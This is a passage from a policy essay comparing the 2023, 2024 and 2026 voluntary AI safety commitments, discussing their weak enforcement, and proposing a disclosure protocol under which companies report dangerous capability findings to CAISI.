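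Supporters also hope that voluntary commitments will lead to laws. The Biden administration called its commitments a "bridge to government action", and three months after the first companies signed, it ordered developers to report certain test results. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The 2026 accord likewise says that it may make sense to turn its measures into law "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act already includes many of the same principles.

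The voluntary commitments outlasted the Biden order, which President Trump revoked while leaving the commitments in place. But the companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information, which was much weaker than the order's requirement to report test results.

### Where they fall short

A company can break a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some of the access came later, but the companies faced no penalty for the delay.

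Connor Martin, who worked on binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, makes a similar criticism of the accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Martin notes that the accord says the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that nobody can prove a company has failed to believe something. He also considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. He is slightly too harsh about the wording, because the accord's final sentence says the companies "are committed to doing this". But he is right on the larger point that the accord doesn't change the commercial reasons for putting money and computing power into more capable models instead of safety.

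Vague terms make voluntary commitments harder to enforce. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* note that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", and lets companies decide for themselves what safety means. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a public promise can have some legal force. But a regulator could much more easily prove that a company missed a 72-hour deadline than that it failed to "work toward information sharing".

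A voluntary commitment can also replace a law rather than lead to one. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. That risk seems greater with the 2026 accord than with the 2023 commitments, because the Biden administration described the 2023 commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, whereas President Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

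Even cooperation among the signatories is legally risky. Under the accord, they will meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Martin suggests that the president's signature might signal that federal antitrust officials would tolerate such meetings, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

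### What a disclosure protocol would add

The voluntary commitments mostly describe how a responsible company behaves, while a disclosure protocol would set out what the company's staff should do on the day they get an alarming result.

| Question | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 | Disclosure protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a finding? | Unnamed companies and governments | Trusted actors, "as appropriate" | The auditor and board committee | A named coordinator, which warns defenders |
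| What makes a report due? | A release, for public reports only | Nothing; thresholds trigger the company's own safeguards | Nothing specific | An agreed test result or a fixed date |
| How soon? | No deadline | No deadline for findings | No deadline for findings | Within days if severe, otherwise quarterly |
| What protects the sender? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A written agreement on how the coordinator may use the report |
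| What if nobody reports? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The coordinator follows up; fines would need a law |

Model M, the imaginary model that can attack a water plant, illustrates the difference once novices can use it and a rival's equally capable model is four months away. Under the accord, the developer's internal team records the result, the auditor confirms that the monitoring worked, and the board committee approves tighter limits on access. The developer has then kept all its promises, but the water companies still don't know about the capability, and their plants are still vulnerable when the rival's model appears.

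Under the 2023 commitments, the developer wouldn't owe the public a new report, because it hasn't released a new model. Under the Seoul commitments, it might decide that telling its home government was appropriate. Under a disclosure protocol, it would tell the coordinator within days. If the coordinator followed the tiered plan described earlier, large water companies would have instructions in the third week, about 14 weeks before the rival's release.

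The companies could add most of this to the accord without a new law. They have to agree on minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 anyway, and those standards could include four rules:

- When a test result reaches an agreed trigger, the internal team reports it to CAISI within 72 hours, without waiting for the board.
- The external auditor compares the company's test logs with its reports and tells CAISI directly if one is missing.
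- Every quarter, the board committee confirms in writing that the company has sent every report that was due.
- CAISI publishes whether each company filed its quarterly report on time, but not what the report contained.

The last rule would address a weakness in the evidence about the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues want companies to make promises that the public can verify, but the most important capability reports have to stay secret at first. If every company files a report each quarter, even when it has found nothing alarming, the public can check that companies are reporting without learning about any capability.

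Engineers may speak less freely to an auditor who can contact the government, so the auditor's duty to do so should cover only missing reports, not every problem the auditor sees. The hardest part would be getting the companies and CAISI to agree on the triggers, though they could begin with a few severe cases in hacking and biology and add others later.

A promise to follow these rules would still be voluntary, and some of the protections companies want would still depend on Congress. A developer could also withdraw as soon as it discovered something alarming. To make this harder, each company could sign an agreement with CAISI that required it to give six months' notice before leaving and to keep reporting any capability it discovered during that time.
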